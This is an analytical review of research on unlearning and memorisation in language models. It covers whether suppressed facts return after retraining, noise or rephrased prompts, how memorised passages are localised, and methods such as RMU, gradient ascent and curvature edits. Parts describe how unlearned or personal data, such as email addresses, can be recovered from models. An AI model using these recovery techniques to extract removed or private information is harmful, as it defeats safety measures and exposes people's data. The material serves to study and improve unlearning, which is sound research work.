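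The greater loss near the target, which all eight curves share, might still partly reflect real dependence. Wybitul and colleagues could estimate how much, because they decided when to stop unlearning by comparing their models' error on biology with that of a model trained without biology. Measuring the error of the model trained without biology on medicine, chemistry and earth science would show how much of the loss in those fields retraining would also have caused.

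For larger models, the filtered models from O'Brien and colleagues would be a good reference, since their filter also targeted the subjects in WMDP-Bio. Testing the filtered and unfiltered models on the RippleBench questions would produce a ripple curve for missing data. Applying RMU or ELM to the same unfiltered model and repeating the questions would produce a curve for unlearning. The gentler filter would be the better choice because it removed fewer harmless documents.

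## Does unlearned content come back through related knowledge?

A model that seems to have unlearned a fact sometimes produces it again, such as after further training or when asked in a different way. If memory is relational, the remaining knowledge should help restore what unlearning removed. But a fact can also come back for other reasons.

Suppose someone makes a model unlearn which port a ferry sails from. In *suppression*, the weights still hold the answer, and the unlearning only stops the model from producing it. In *deduction*, the weights no longer hold the answer, but they still hold facts that together imply it, such as which company owns the ferry and which port all that company's ships sail from. In *relational recovery*, the remaining facts don't imply the answer, but the ferry's remaining links, such as those to its owner and captain, keep its vector close to the port's. In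 the triangle of linked entities, for example, the deleted link B–C still scored 0.35 because B and C were both linked to A.

### Facts that can't help to restore each other

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tried to separate hidden facts from removed ones. By their definition, unlearning has removed the answer to a question if

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

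Y is the answer, θ is the trained model's weights, and U(θ) is the weights after unlearning. I is mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one quantity from the other. For example, if the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different.

Nobody can calculate how much unlearned information remains in a large model, so researchers estimated it. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on four-fifths of them, and tested it on the rest. They chose facts that don't help in guessing one another, such as the years of major 20th-century events. The recovery rate is the retrained model's accuracy on the held-out facts divided by the original model's accuracy on them after the same training.

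For facts that Llama learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. The extra training contained no information about the held-out facts, so the answers must still have been in the model's weights. This is easy to explain if unlearning had suppressed all the facts in a similar way, so that training on some of them also undid the suppression of the others.

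The explanation is less certain for real events than it seems. Unlearning may remove a treaty's date from a model but leave information about who signed it and who was in office at the time, which could be enough for the model to pick the right year from a short list. Deeb and Roger intended to use only facts that nobody could guess from the rest of the training data, but this is hard to guarantee for historical events.

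Their test with invented birthdays doesn't have this problem, because they fine-tuned Llama on random birth years for random names, so no other knowledge could help. As a check, they took a model that had never seen the birthdays, trained it on four-fifths of them and tested it on the rest. It scored at most 31.2%, where guessing among four options gives 25%. After unlearning, the recovery rate for models that had learned the birthdays was high with RMU but below 35% with the other two methods. The rate isn't corrected for guessing. If the original model knew nearly every birthday, guessing alone would give a rate of about 25%, so those two methods left little that the test could recover.

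Relational recovery would predict this difference between real and invented facts, since historical dates have plenty of related knowledge around them and the invented birthdays have none. Deeb and Roger suspect instead that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. They tried only one fine-tuned dataset, so their results don't show which explanation is right. A test could distinguish them by using a second set of invented people, each with many related facts that gave no clue to the birth year. If relational recovery is right, these birthdays should come back more often than those in the first set.

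But related knowledge can't explain why the birthdays came back after RMU. RMU pushes the model's activations in a random direction, which could easily stop the model from recalling a fact without removing it.

Deeb and Roger also checked whether their test can detect facts that are certainly still in the model. They stored birthdays in the first half of the model's layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and the test brought it back to 83%. But they warn that the test could miss facts if an unlearning method hid each one in a different part of the network, so a low recovery rate doesn't prove that a fact is gone.

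### Passages that return without unlearning

Passages can also disappear from a model's memory and return during ordinary training. In *Uncovering Latent Memories*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2024) studied passages that two models, Pythia 1B and Amber 7B, had apparently been trained on only once. They gave each saved version of a model 32 tokens of a passage and counted how many token changes would turn the model's continuation into the true next 64 tokens.

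The counts rose and fell between versions, but their average showed no clear trend. Some passages were more than 50 changes away from the original in one version of Pythia and fewer than 10 in a later one. Duan and colleagues call these latent memories. They propose that the memory stays fixed and that later training changes only the "readout", meaning how the memory reaches the output.

If so, random changes to the weights should sometimes make the model reproduce the passage too. To test this, the researchers made 200 slightly altered copies of a model and kept the output closest to the original text. This recovered latent passages, but not passages that the model had never reproduced or had not yet been trained on. The model's prediction error was also much lower on the latent passages than on the others, even while it was continuing them wrongly.

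Random noise can bring back a latent memory despite having no relation to any passage, so related text evidently isn't required. In Borkar and colleagues' experiments, however, most of the email addresses failed to appear once the later training text no longer contained matching names.

The models may have seen these passages more than once. Duan and colleagues counted another text as a repeat only if it shared a run of at least 30 tokens with the passage, which would have missed many fuzzy duplicates. Their published examples include an open-access licence notice, an automatic reply from a chat channel and a website disclaimer, and a model could have learned such wording from other versions. The noise test doesn't rule this out, because its unseen passages weren't chosen to be equally formulaic.

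*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that further training on real books revived recall of unrelated books, while training on synthetic text did not. This suggests that the recalled text was already in the weights.

### Facts that follow from other facts

In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) studied removed facts that the remaining facts imply, unlike those Deeb and Roger studied. If a model unlearns that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross, but retains the facts that her husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross, then the removed fact follows from the family rules in their experiment. They call a fact *deeply unlearned* only if the retained facts and a given set of rules don't imply it.

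To unlearn this fact deeply, a method has to remove the fact and at least one of the two supporting facts. Wu and colleagues define recall as the share of such a minimal set that the method removes, so higher recall means more thorough forgetting. If the method removes only the target, recall is 1/2. Where several minimal sets would work, they use the one the method covered best. Their accuracy measure is the share of all other facts that the model keeps.

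In one study, researchers invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, and wrote 48 rules of deduction. They fine-tuned four models on the facts and tried four unlearning methods on 55 target facts, one at a time. No method averaged 0.8 on both recall and the share of other facts kept. The best result came from gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B, which kept 77% of the other facts when recall reached 0.8. Unlearning damaged knowledge of family relationships more than of biographical facts, as the ripple effects in other unlearning experiments would suggest.

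Gradient ascent could remove a target fact while removing little else, so the model failed a direct question even though it still knew facts that implied the answer. Those facts evidently didn't restore the answer automatically. This is only weak evidence against recovery through related knowledge, because gradient ascent trains against that particular answer and might also suppress it when the model infers it from other facts.

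Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, extended the idea to real facts, where inference is less clear-cut. They chose 200 facts that each of two models knew, from a database built partly from Wikipedia, and applied five unlearning methods. They then asked the model about chains of up to three facts linking the two things that the unlearned fact connects. OpenAI's o4-mini rated from 0 to 5 how well someone could infer the unlearned fact from the facts that the model still accepted.

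The unlearning score was the average relative fall in this rating. In most tests, the score was at least 20% lower when o4-mini saw the supporting facts than when it saw only the target. Some of the largest differences mean little. In one test, the score fell by 74%, from 0.027 to 0.007, but the unlearning had hardly worked even when o4-mini saw only the target. In another, the score fell only from 0.963 to 0.941, but the unlearned model gave the same answers as before to only 61% of questions about neighbouring facts, so it had probably lost many of the supporting facts too.

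The ratings also include plausible guesses. In one example, the removed fact is that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. The supporting facts are that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place. These facts make the answer likely but don't imply it, since owners can hire more than one architect.

The most recent work is on choosing which supporting facts to remove. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B and facts from the Harry Potter novels. They looked for chains of facts that support a target fact. Among the sets of facts whose removal would break every chain, they removed the one in which the model had the lowest total confidence.

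In their example, a model unlearns that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings but retains the facts that Arthur is their father and Molly is their mother. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the model's confidence is 0.95 that Arthur is Ron's father and 0.80 that he is Ginny's, and 0.90 and 0.70 for Molly. Breaking both chains requires removing one fact about each parent. The choice with the lowest total confidence is the two facts about Ginny, at 0.80 + 0.70 = 1.50.

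Wang and colleagues report that the model could still infer the targets when the supporting facts remained. Removing a selected set of those facts made it forget the targets more thoroughly, without the large loss of other abilities that comes from removing too much. They also found more chains by translating vectors from the model's middle layers into entity names, including some that the model's written answers left out. This fits the weak form of the claim, because processing one entity seems to activate others connected to it.

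A model could deduce a missing fact from related ones however it stores them. In a card index with one fact per card, for example, a reader can work out the fact on a missing card from the other cards. But deduction could not restore a passage word for word unless the facts determined its wording.

### Do well-connected facts leak more?

*What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* asks whether a fact's connections predict whether it comes back after unlearning. The study covers the Harry Potter novels and US senators from 2000 to 2010. For each subject, the researchers built a graph that links entities mentioned in the same chapter or Wikipedia article. They then scored each prompt by the entities it names:

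score(x) = Σ freq(n) × 0.85^hops(n)

The sum is over the entities n in prompt x. freq(n) is how often the prompt names n, and hops(n) is the number of links between n and the nearest of a chosen group of central entities. A prompt that names Harry Potter once and a character two links away once scores 1 + 0.85² = 1.72. The score depends on the prompt's wording, so two questions about the same fact can have very different scores.

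The researchers took 300 Harry Potter prompts from an earlier paper, *Who's Harry Potter?*, and wrote 300 about the senators. GPT-4 then rephrased each prompt in three persuasive styles. The researchers tested four models with 2.7 to 13 billion weights, before and after two kinds of unlearning. WHP, the method from *Who's Harry Potter?*, trains a model to give generic continuations instead of the facts. GA+KL combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on retained text.

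Before unlearning, prompts with higher scores got more factual answers, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. After WHP, the correlations were still positive, at 0.16 to 0.33. After GA+KL, they were negative for both subjects and all four models, at −0.14 to −0.25.

The study attributes the reversal to shared weights. WHP hides an answer but leaves the connections to it intact, so well-connected facts are still easier to recover. Under gradient ascent, each step against one fact also damages facts that share weights with it, and a well-connected fact shares weights with many others in the forget set. This agrees with the gradient formula for unlearning, in which the damage to a text depends on how well its gradient matches those of the forget set.

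To test for causation, the researchers rewrote 100 low-scoring and 100 high-scoring prompts per subject so that they named more or fewer entities. The share of factual content in the answers changed as follows:

| Change to the prompts | After WHP | After GA+KL |
|---|---|---|
| Low scores raised | 0.11 to 0.69 | 0.13 to 0.04 |
| High scores lowered | 0.74 to 0.12 | 0.37 to 0.62 |

The changes go in the directions that the correlations predict. But in the last column, high-scoring prompts got more factual answers than low-scoring ones before rewriting, even under GA+KL (0.37 against 0.13), where the correlation is negative. This may be because the researchers calculated the correlations within each prompt style. Across styles, the style with the highest average score got more factual answers than direct questions did under GA+KL. The sign of the relation therefore seems to depend on which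 prompts are compared, as well as on the unlearning method.

The rewriting also changed what the prompts were about. One prompt that named four characters in the Room of Requirement became a sentence about several students in a hidden room. The printed instructions had the judge models estimate how much of each answer was objectively verifiable, not whether it contained the unlearned fact. A model could therefore score well by repeating names from a detailed prompt or making safe general statements in reply to a vague one.

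If the scores do reflect recall, the rise from 0.37 to 0.62 is hard to reconcile with the study's view that GA+KL comes closer to real erasure. Rewriting a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so the model must still have contained the information. The main characters' names could explain the pattern without relational storage. Gradient ascent trained the models against text full of those names, so a prompt that repeats them may trigger more of the damage from that training, wherever the model stores the fact.

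The researchers also trained classifiers to predict which prompts would get factual answers, and tested them on held-out prompts. The best AUC was 0.834, from a random forest, which combines many decision trees, while a simpler logistic regression reached 0.799. These figures are a poor guide to how much connections matter, because the classifiers also used the unlearning method, the model's size, the subject and the style of the prompt, and because a third of the data came from models before any unlearning, which gave more factual answers. Single measures of connection reached an AUC of only about 0.51, barely better than chance, though pooling conditions with opposite effects would tend to hide a real relation. When the researchers trained the logistic regression on one subject and tested it on the other, the AUC was 0.65 to 0.69.

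### Which results point to relational recovery?

| Result | Hidden but separate storage | Relational recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Invented birthdays return after RMU | Fits | Doesn't fit, because they have no related facts |
| Real-world facts return after training on independent ones | Fits | Fits if other knowledge helps |
| Passages return during later training | Fits | Fits only if near-copies helped |
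| Removed facts follow from retained ones | Fits | Fits, but doesn't require it |
| Connections have opposite effects after WHP and GA+KL | Fits if names trigger the damage | Fits if connected facts share weights |

"Separate" here means only that the model can retain a fact without relying on related facts. The birthdays could still share weights with each other and with everything else in the model.

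All of these results can be explained without relational recovery. The closest to a clear case is in *When Forgotten Facts Return*, where unlearned facts came back through shared entities. But the facts came back less strongly in the retrained system, which had the same remaining facts, so the stronger return after unlearning must come from something the unlearning left behind.

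## Can a memorised text be stored or removed on its own?

An unlearning method may leave part of a memory behind because it changes the wrong weights. On one view, a memorised text has its own weights, and finding them would make it possible to delete the text and leave everything else intact. Researchers call the search for such weights localisation. One text stored this way would disprove the strong form of the claim.

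### Neurons, attention heads and planted passages

Early attempts to locate memorised text within a model had some success. In 2023, Pratyush Maini and others looked for individual neurons (the units that make up a network's layers) that hold memorised examples, and switched them off to make the network forget. In 2024, Stoehr and others linked memorised paragraphs in a small GPT-Neo model to a particular attention head. But *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) showed that editing weights in one place can change a fact that the usual methods had located elsewhere. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that the edited weights held the memory.

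Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, argued that memorised texts are not stored in dedicated weights. They took saved versions of Pythia and continued training each one twice on the same data, but added new passages at regular intervals to one of the two runs. The passages came from web pages published after Pythia's training data was collected. This gave them a model that had memorised the passages and a nearly identical control model that had never seen them.

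The researchers first tested which part of a prompt recall depends on. They gave the model the opening of a memorised passage and replaced the model's activations at one token and one layer with activations from a random text. If the model then predicted a different next token, the original prediction had depended on the replaced activations. They repeated this for every token of the opening at every layer.

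Many of the recited tokens didn't depend on the opening. In the first sentence of *Harry Potter*, "thank" depended on it but the "you" after it didn't, presumably because "you" usually follows "thank" in English. The share of tokens that depended on the opening fell as the recitation went on. Huang and colleagues concluded that the model may memorise only some of the tokens and predict the rest as it would in any other text.

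The second experiment copied activations from the model that had memorised the passages into the control model. It tested 2,000 tokens from 120 memorised sequences, using models with 160 million weights. About a quarter of these tokens were excluded because the control model could already predict them. For the rest, copying the final layer's activations made the control model produce the correct next token 85% of the time. But copying from any single layer almost never made it produce four memorised tokens in a row.

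Huang and colleagues also gave each layer its input from the other model and used the control model's own weights to compute the output. In most layers, this achieved more than half of the effect of copying the output directly, so weights that had never been trained on the passage contributed much of the computation needed to recite it. In a few of the lowest layers the figure was only about 30%, and the researchers think these layers probably do store memorised information.

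This is good evidence for the weaker claim that recall uses weights that other content also uses. It is weaker evidence about where the passage itself is stored. A model could spread a passage over many activations while processing it and still store what is specific to that passage in a few weights, and the results for the low layers suggest something like this. The experiment also doesn't show that recall needs related text, since a model can learn general English without any text on the passage's subject.

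Huang and colleagues also tested three methods for removing memorised text from GPT-Neo. Each was meant to stop the model from continuing a 50-token prompt with the 50 tokens it had memorised. After gradient ascent, the model's continuation matched the original for 19 tokens on average, but with slightly longer, shorter or reworded prompts, the best match rose to 31–35 tokens. Switching off selected neurons worked better, reducing the matches to 4 tokens for the original prompt and 11–14 for the altered ones, though the model often repeated itself. The altered prompts had an advantage, because the researchers took the best result from about a thousand of them and some contained up to 20 tokens of the answer. However, anyone trying to extract a text could do the same.

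### Separate neurons for repeated text

Huang and colleagues studied models trained in the ordinary way. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, asked whether a different kind of training could keep memorised text separate. They first tested how ordinary training handles two kinds of repeated text, using models trained on about 20,000 simple children's stories. In one version, 100 further stories appeared 128 times each. In the other, the repeated texts had strings of random tokens attached. The researchers then used two standard methods to find the neurons responsible for the repeated texts and switched those neurons off.

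With both methods, removing the ordinary stories harmed the model's predictions on new stories more than removing the random strings did. One of the methods worked very well on the random strings but poorly on the stories. Ghosal and colleagues explain this with a proof for a simplified network. Training tends to find a solution with small weights, and reusing features already learned for other text keeps the weights smaller than building separate ones does.

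Part of the difference may come from the measure of forgetting, which was the rise in prediction error on the repeated text. A model that has never seen a particular children's story can still predict much of it from other stories, so the error on a forgotten story can't rise very far unless the model breaks. The error on random tokens can rise much further. But this wouldn't explain why removing stories did more damage to the model.

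The obvious remedy is to decide in advance where memories should go. Ghosal and colleagues tried this by letting the repeated stories change only certain neurons and the other stories change only the rest, much as in *Gradient Routing*. The model learned less well, and removing the reserved neurons made it worse still. The other neurons had been learning while the reserved ones were active, and had come to rely on them. (Selective Gradient Masking guards against this by sometimes setting the reserved weights to zero during training.)

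Their own method works as follows:

1. In each feed-forward layer, 70% of the neurons are active for every text. The remaining 30% form a pool for memorised content.
2. Every text has an identifier, which determines the part of the pool that is active when the model trains on that text. A repeated text always gets the same part.
3. Other texts rarely use that exact combination of neurons, so they overwrite little of what it has learned. What all the texts have in common builds up in the shared neurons.
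4. After training, the experimenters switch off the whole pool.

In the small experiment, this raised the error on the repeated stories to about 66% of that of a model that had not memorised them, while predictions on new stories stayed about as good as after ordinary training. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, trained mostly on web text, switching off the pool closed at least half of the gap in error between repeated and new stories.

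So a model doesn't have to store ordinary prose in the same weights as its general language ability, and how much it does depends partly on the training method. But the remaining gap means the shared neurons still hold some memory of the stories. The results are prediction errors, so they don't show how many stories the model could still recite. The method also doesn't store each text separately. There are far fewer pool neurons than texts, so many texts share each neuron, and the experimenters remove all the memorised content together.

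### Deleting the directions that few texts use

Memorised text may also be stored partly separately in models that have trained normally. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for it in the curvature of the model's error, which is how sharply the error rises when the weights move in a given direction. Earlier work had found high curvature for individual memorised texts. When Merullo and colleagues averaged the curvature over many texts, memorisation was associated with low curvature instead.

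Suppose one direction matters to only one memorised passage out of 1,000 texts, with a curvature of 100 for that passage and 0 for the others. Its average curvature is 0.1. Another direction has a curvature of just 1, but for every text, so its average is 1. A low average therefore marks directions that matter to few texts.

To find these directions, the researchers ran about 20 million tokens through OLMo 2 7B. They recorded the activations entering each of the chosen weight matrices and the gradients coming back to it. They then wrote the matrix W as a sum of components

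W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢ vⱼᵀ

where vⱼ is a pattern in the activations, uᵢ is a pattern in the gradients, and Cᵢⱼ is the strength of the component that links them. The estimated curvature of a component is λᵢμⱼ, the product of two numbers that measure how strong the two patterns are across the data. In three of the model's later layers, they kept the components with the highest curvature until these made up 60% of the total, and set the others to zero.

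The curvature edit reduced the share of a set of memorised web passages that the model could recite exactly from 99.9% to 3.4%. For a set of historical quotations, the share fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. After a competing method, which learns from a list of memorised passages which weights to switch off, the model could still recite 6% of the web passages and 60% of the quotations. The curvature edit needed such a list only to choose which layers to edit.

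Other abilities survived to very different degrees:

| Task | Share of the original score after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy on facts fell most for rare ones. It fell by 78% for companies' chief executives, one of the rarest types tested, but barely changed for some of the most common types.

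This is probably the best evidence for separate storage from a normally trained model, because the edit stopped nearly all recitation and left reasoning intact. The loss of facts doesn't count against separate storage. The edit deleted every narrowly used direction in the chosen parts of the model, so it would have removed rare facts even if each had its own direction. But the edit was too broad to show whether a single passage can be deleted without damaging its neighbours. It also made the model worse at predicting other text, raising its perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8.

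### Memories that other training leaves alone

If a model stores a passage in weights dedicated to that passage, training on other texts should neither strengthen nor weaken the model's memory of it. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) measured this in Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared memorised passages that appear more than five times in the training data with those that appear five times or fewer, and with passages the models had not memorised.

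They split the effect of each part of a training update into three factors:

change in error on x = −‖Φ(x)‖ ‖u‖ cos(Φ(x), u)

Φ(x) is the gradient of the error on passage x, averaged over the step, and its length measures how sensitive that error is to changes in the weights. The vector u is the part of the update that comes from a particular text, and its length measures how far that text moves the weights. The cosine of the angle between Φ(x) and u measures their alignment. It is positive if the update helps the model predict x and negative if it makes the prediction worse.

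In the model with 1 billion weights, the alignment of a passage with its own update was 0.3 to 0.4 for the often-repeated passages, about 0.25 for the rare ones and about 0.18 for passages that the model didn't memorise. Alignment with the rest of the training data differed more. It stayed close to zero for the rare passages, but for the repeated ones it turned negative early in training and kept falling, so training on other text constantly weakened the model's memory of them and the repeated copies had to restore it.

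Rare memorised passages seem to lie in directions that other training hardly affects, as we would expect if they were stored separately. But this result is an average over a large batch of general training text. Such a batch would contain very little about, say, a particular ferry fire, so the few related texts could strongly affect the model's memory of a report of the fire without noticeably changing the average. The researchers also had to simulate the updates, because the Pythia project didn't publish everything needed to reproduce them.

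Eichin and colleagues then used their scores to find the weights that contributed most to memorising the sampled passages. Setting no more than about 2 in 100,000 of the 1-billion-weight model's weights to zero stopped it from reciting any of them. Its prediction error on passages it had not memorised changed by less than 0.1. In models with up to 1 billion weights, disabling a single attention head also stopped the recitation, which resembles Stoehr's result.

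This is weaker evidence than it first appears that memorised text sits in a few weights. The passages had nothing in common except that the model had memorised them, yet they all disappeared together. A single attention head is unlikely to hold them all. More likely, it does something the model needs to recite any passage, and Eichin and colleagues themselves describe a shared mechanism that forms in the first layer early in training. Disabling it would stop recitation wherever the model stores the wording. Researchers could test this by choosing the weights using half of the passages and checking recall of the other half. If the model lost those too, the weights would be involved in recall generally and not specific to any one passage.

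### Does it help to know the right weights?

Ghosal and colleagues chose the neurons in advance, but the rest of these researchers had to infer where the memories were. In two further studies, the experimenters also chose the location, by letting the training data change only certain weights. They then tested whether unlearning works better when restricted to those weights, and reached conclusions that seem to conflict.

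Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, used the fictitious authors from TOFU and two models, one with 7 billion weights and one with 8 billion. They first trained each model on the authors it was supposed to keep. Then they trained it on the remaining authors, changing only a random 10% of the vectors that the feed-forward layers use to store information. Finally, they made the model unlearn the second group by changing either the same 10% or a different random 10%.

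Using the right weights made no detectable difference to the balance between forgetting and retention, which the researchers scored over the whole course of unlearning (higher is better). With one method on Llama 3.1 8B, the right weights scored 0.619 and the wrong ones 0.625. The differences were similarly small for the other three methods and the other model, and none was statistically significant.

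Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, planted the personal details of invented people in models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own 5% of the weights. (With 1% or 2%, the models couldn't memorise enough.) They then made the models forget three of the groups. The localisation score in the table below is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from those groups' share ranks above a randomly chosen weight from elsewhere as a target of the unlearning, so 0.5 is chance. The results are for email addresses in the smaller model:

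| Method | Localisation score | Tokens still correct, people to forget | Tokens still correct, people to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit, which edits layers thought to hold facts | 0.500 | 63.2% | 58.8% |
| MemFlex, which uses gradients to choose where to edit | 0.500 | 36.8% | 98.0% |
| SimNPO, which can change any weight | 0.515 | 17.7% | 100% |
| OracleGrad, which has the correct weights supplied | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100% |

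None of the three real methods found the right weights. OracleGrad, which applies ordinary gradient difference to only the correct weights, caused the most forgetting. After further training on other people's details, the model treated with OracleGrad also leaked the fewest forgotten email addresses. Boglioni and colleagues conclude that precise localisation makes unlearning more thorough.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of location, however, because OracleGrad also uses a different training objective from the other methods. It lacks a test of gradient difference restricted to the wrong weights, the kind of comparison Lee and colleagues made. The results for phone and driving-licence numbers are another reason for caution, because SimNPO resisted leaks there as well as OracleGrad did, although it had hardly favoured the right weights. SimNPO did more damage elsewhere, lowering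 the larger model's score on general-knowledge questions by 25 to 31 points, compared with at most 1.5 for OracleGrad.

The two studies could both be right. Perhaps changing almost any part of a model can stop it from giving an answer, as Hase and colleagues' edits suggest, but only changing the weights that hold the answer prevents it from coming back. Lee and colleagues measured what the models produced after unlearning but didn't report trying to bring the answers back. Repeating their comparison and then trying to recover the answers would test this explanation. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) offer some support in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, where they report that unlearning holds up better when it targets the layers that look up a fact than when it targets components chosen for their effect on the output.

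OracleGrad comes close to being a counterexample to the strong form. It removed chosen records and left others intact, with only small changes on general tests. But the experimenters had kept the two sets of records in different weights from the start, and the method also trained on the records to be kept. The two sets also held different kinds of detail, such as email addresses in one and phone numbers in the other, because some methods had performed poorly when both held the same kind. The result shows that a model can store records in a way that allows clean removal, but not that models do so without being made to. Boglioni and colleagues accept that ordinary models may not store memories in one place.

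### Recall that depends on the prompt

Dependence on related training data is easy to confuse with dependence on the prompt. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model still recites a passage when other text comes before it in the prompt. This matters for chatbots that look up documents and add them to the user's question. The researchers took 50,000 passages from a public collection of web text and gave three models the first 32, 64 or 128 tokens of each. These tokens appeared either alone, after a document on a similar subject, or after the least similar document the researchers could find.

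Satvaty and colleagues counted a passage as extractable if the model gave its next 32 tokens a probability above about 1 in 9 million, high enough that someone could obtain them by sampling millions of times. With 128-token openings, Llama 3 8B had 858 such passages in at least one of the three conditions. Most were extractable in all three, and the paper calls these the context-robust core. Most of the others were close to the threshold, and added text pushed some of them below it and, less often, others above it.

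Longer openings made the added text matter less. With 32-token openings, replacing the unrelated document with a related one typically cut Llama's probability of producing the true continuation to about 29% of its previous value, compared with about 96% for 128-token openings.

The experiment can't show which training texts a memory depended on, because the model's weights are the same in all three conditions. It therefore can't establish that the core passages are stored on their own and the rest through their relations to other texts. A licence notice could be in the core because the model trained on thousands of near-copies, and deleting those might destroy the memory. Another passage might be easy to disturb with a longer prompt because the model saw it only a few times, even if no other text helped the model learn it. The researchers also didn't compare these passages with similar text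 that the models had never seen, so some of the core may just be easy to predict.

To connect the two kinds of dependence, researchers would have to retrain a model without the texts related to some core passages and some weaker ones, then compare which group's memorisation falls more.

### Does the type of text settle the dispute?

Ghosal and colleagues' comparison suggests that models store random strings separately and ordinary prose in shared weights. This makes sense, since a model's knowledge of English can help it store a newspaper report but is little help with a random string. Huang and colleagues' results also support this. They planted copies of their passages with the tokens shuffled, and these were harder to memorise than the originals in all but one of the model versions they tested. When a sequence had no clear structure, its tokens depended on more of the opening, especially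 on rare tokens.

The other results fit this pattern less well. The passages that Eichin and colleagues sampled were mostly ordinary English, yet other training barely affected the rare ones. Random strings aren't fully independent of other content either. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, models remembered them much better when unrelated material was mixed into training. Schwarzschild and colleagues inserted four-digit codes twice in the training data, and these left no detectable trace unless the data also contained heavily repeated records.

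How easily a text can be removed is also a poor guide to how the model stores it. Boglioni and colleagues confined all four kinds of personal detail to reserved weights in the same way, but some were harder to remove than others. After SimNPO, the smaller model still got 17.7% of the tokens right for email addresses but only 0.9% for driving-licence numbers. One likely reason is that an email address often contains the person's name, so a model can guess part of it. Ordinary prose gives a model far more to guess from, so it could seem harder to remove even if it were stored as separately as a random string.

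The evidence so far supports a difference of degree between structured and unstructured text. Structured text draws more on what a model has learned from other text, but neither type is always stored separately or always shared. Huang and colleagues' passages and their shuffled copies would suit a stricter test, because both versions contain the same tokens. An experimenter could repeat each version until the model recited both equally well, then find the responsible weights and switch them off. To account for guessing, the experimenter could compare the remaining recall with that of a model that had never seen the passages. If removing the ordinary versions still did more damage to the model, the type of text would affect storage as well as prediction.
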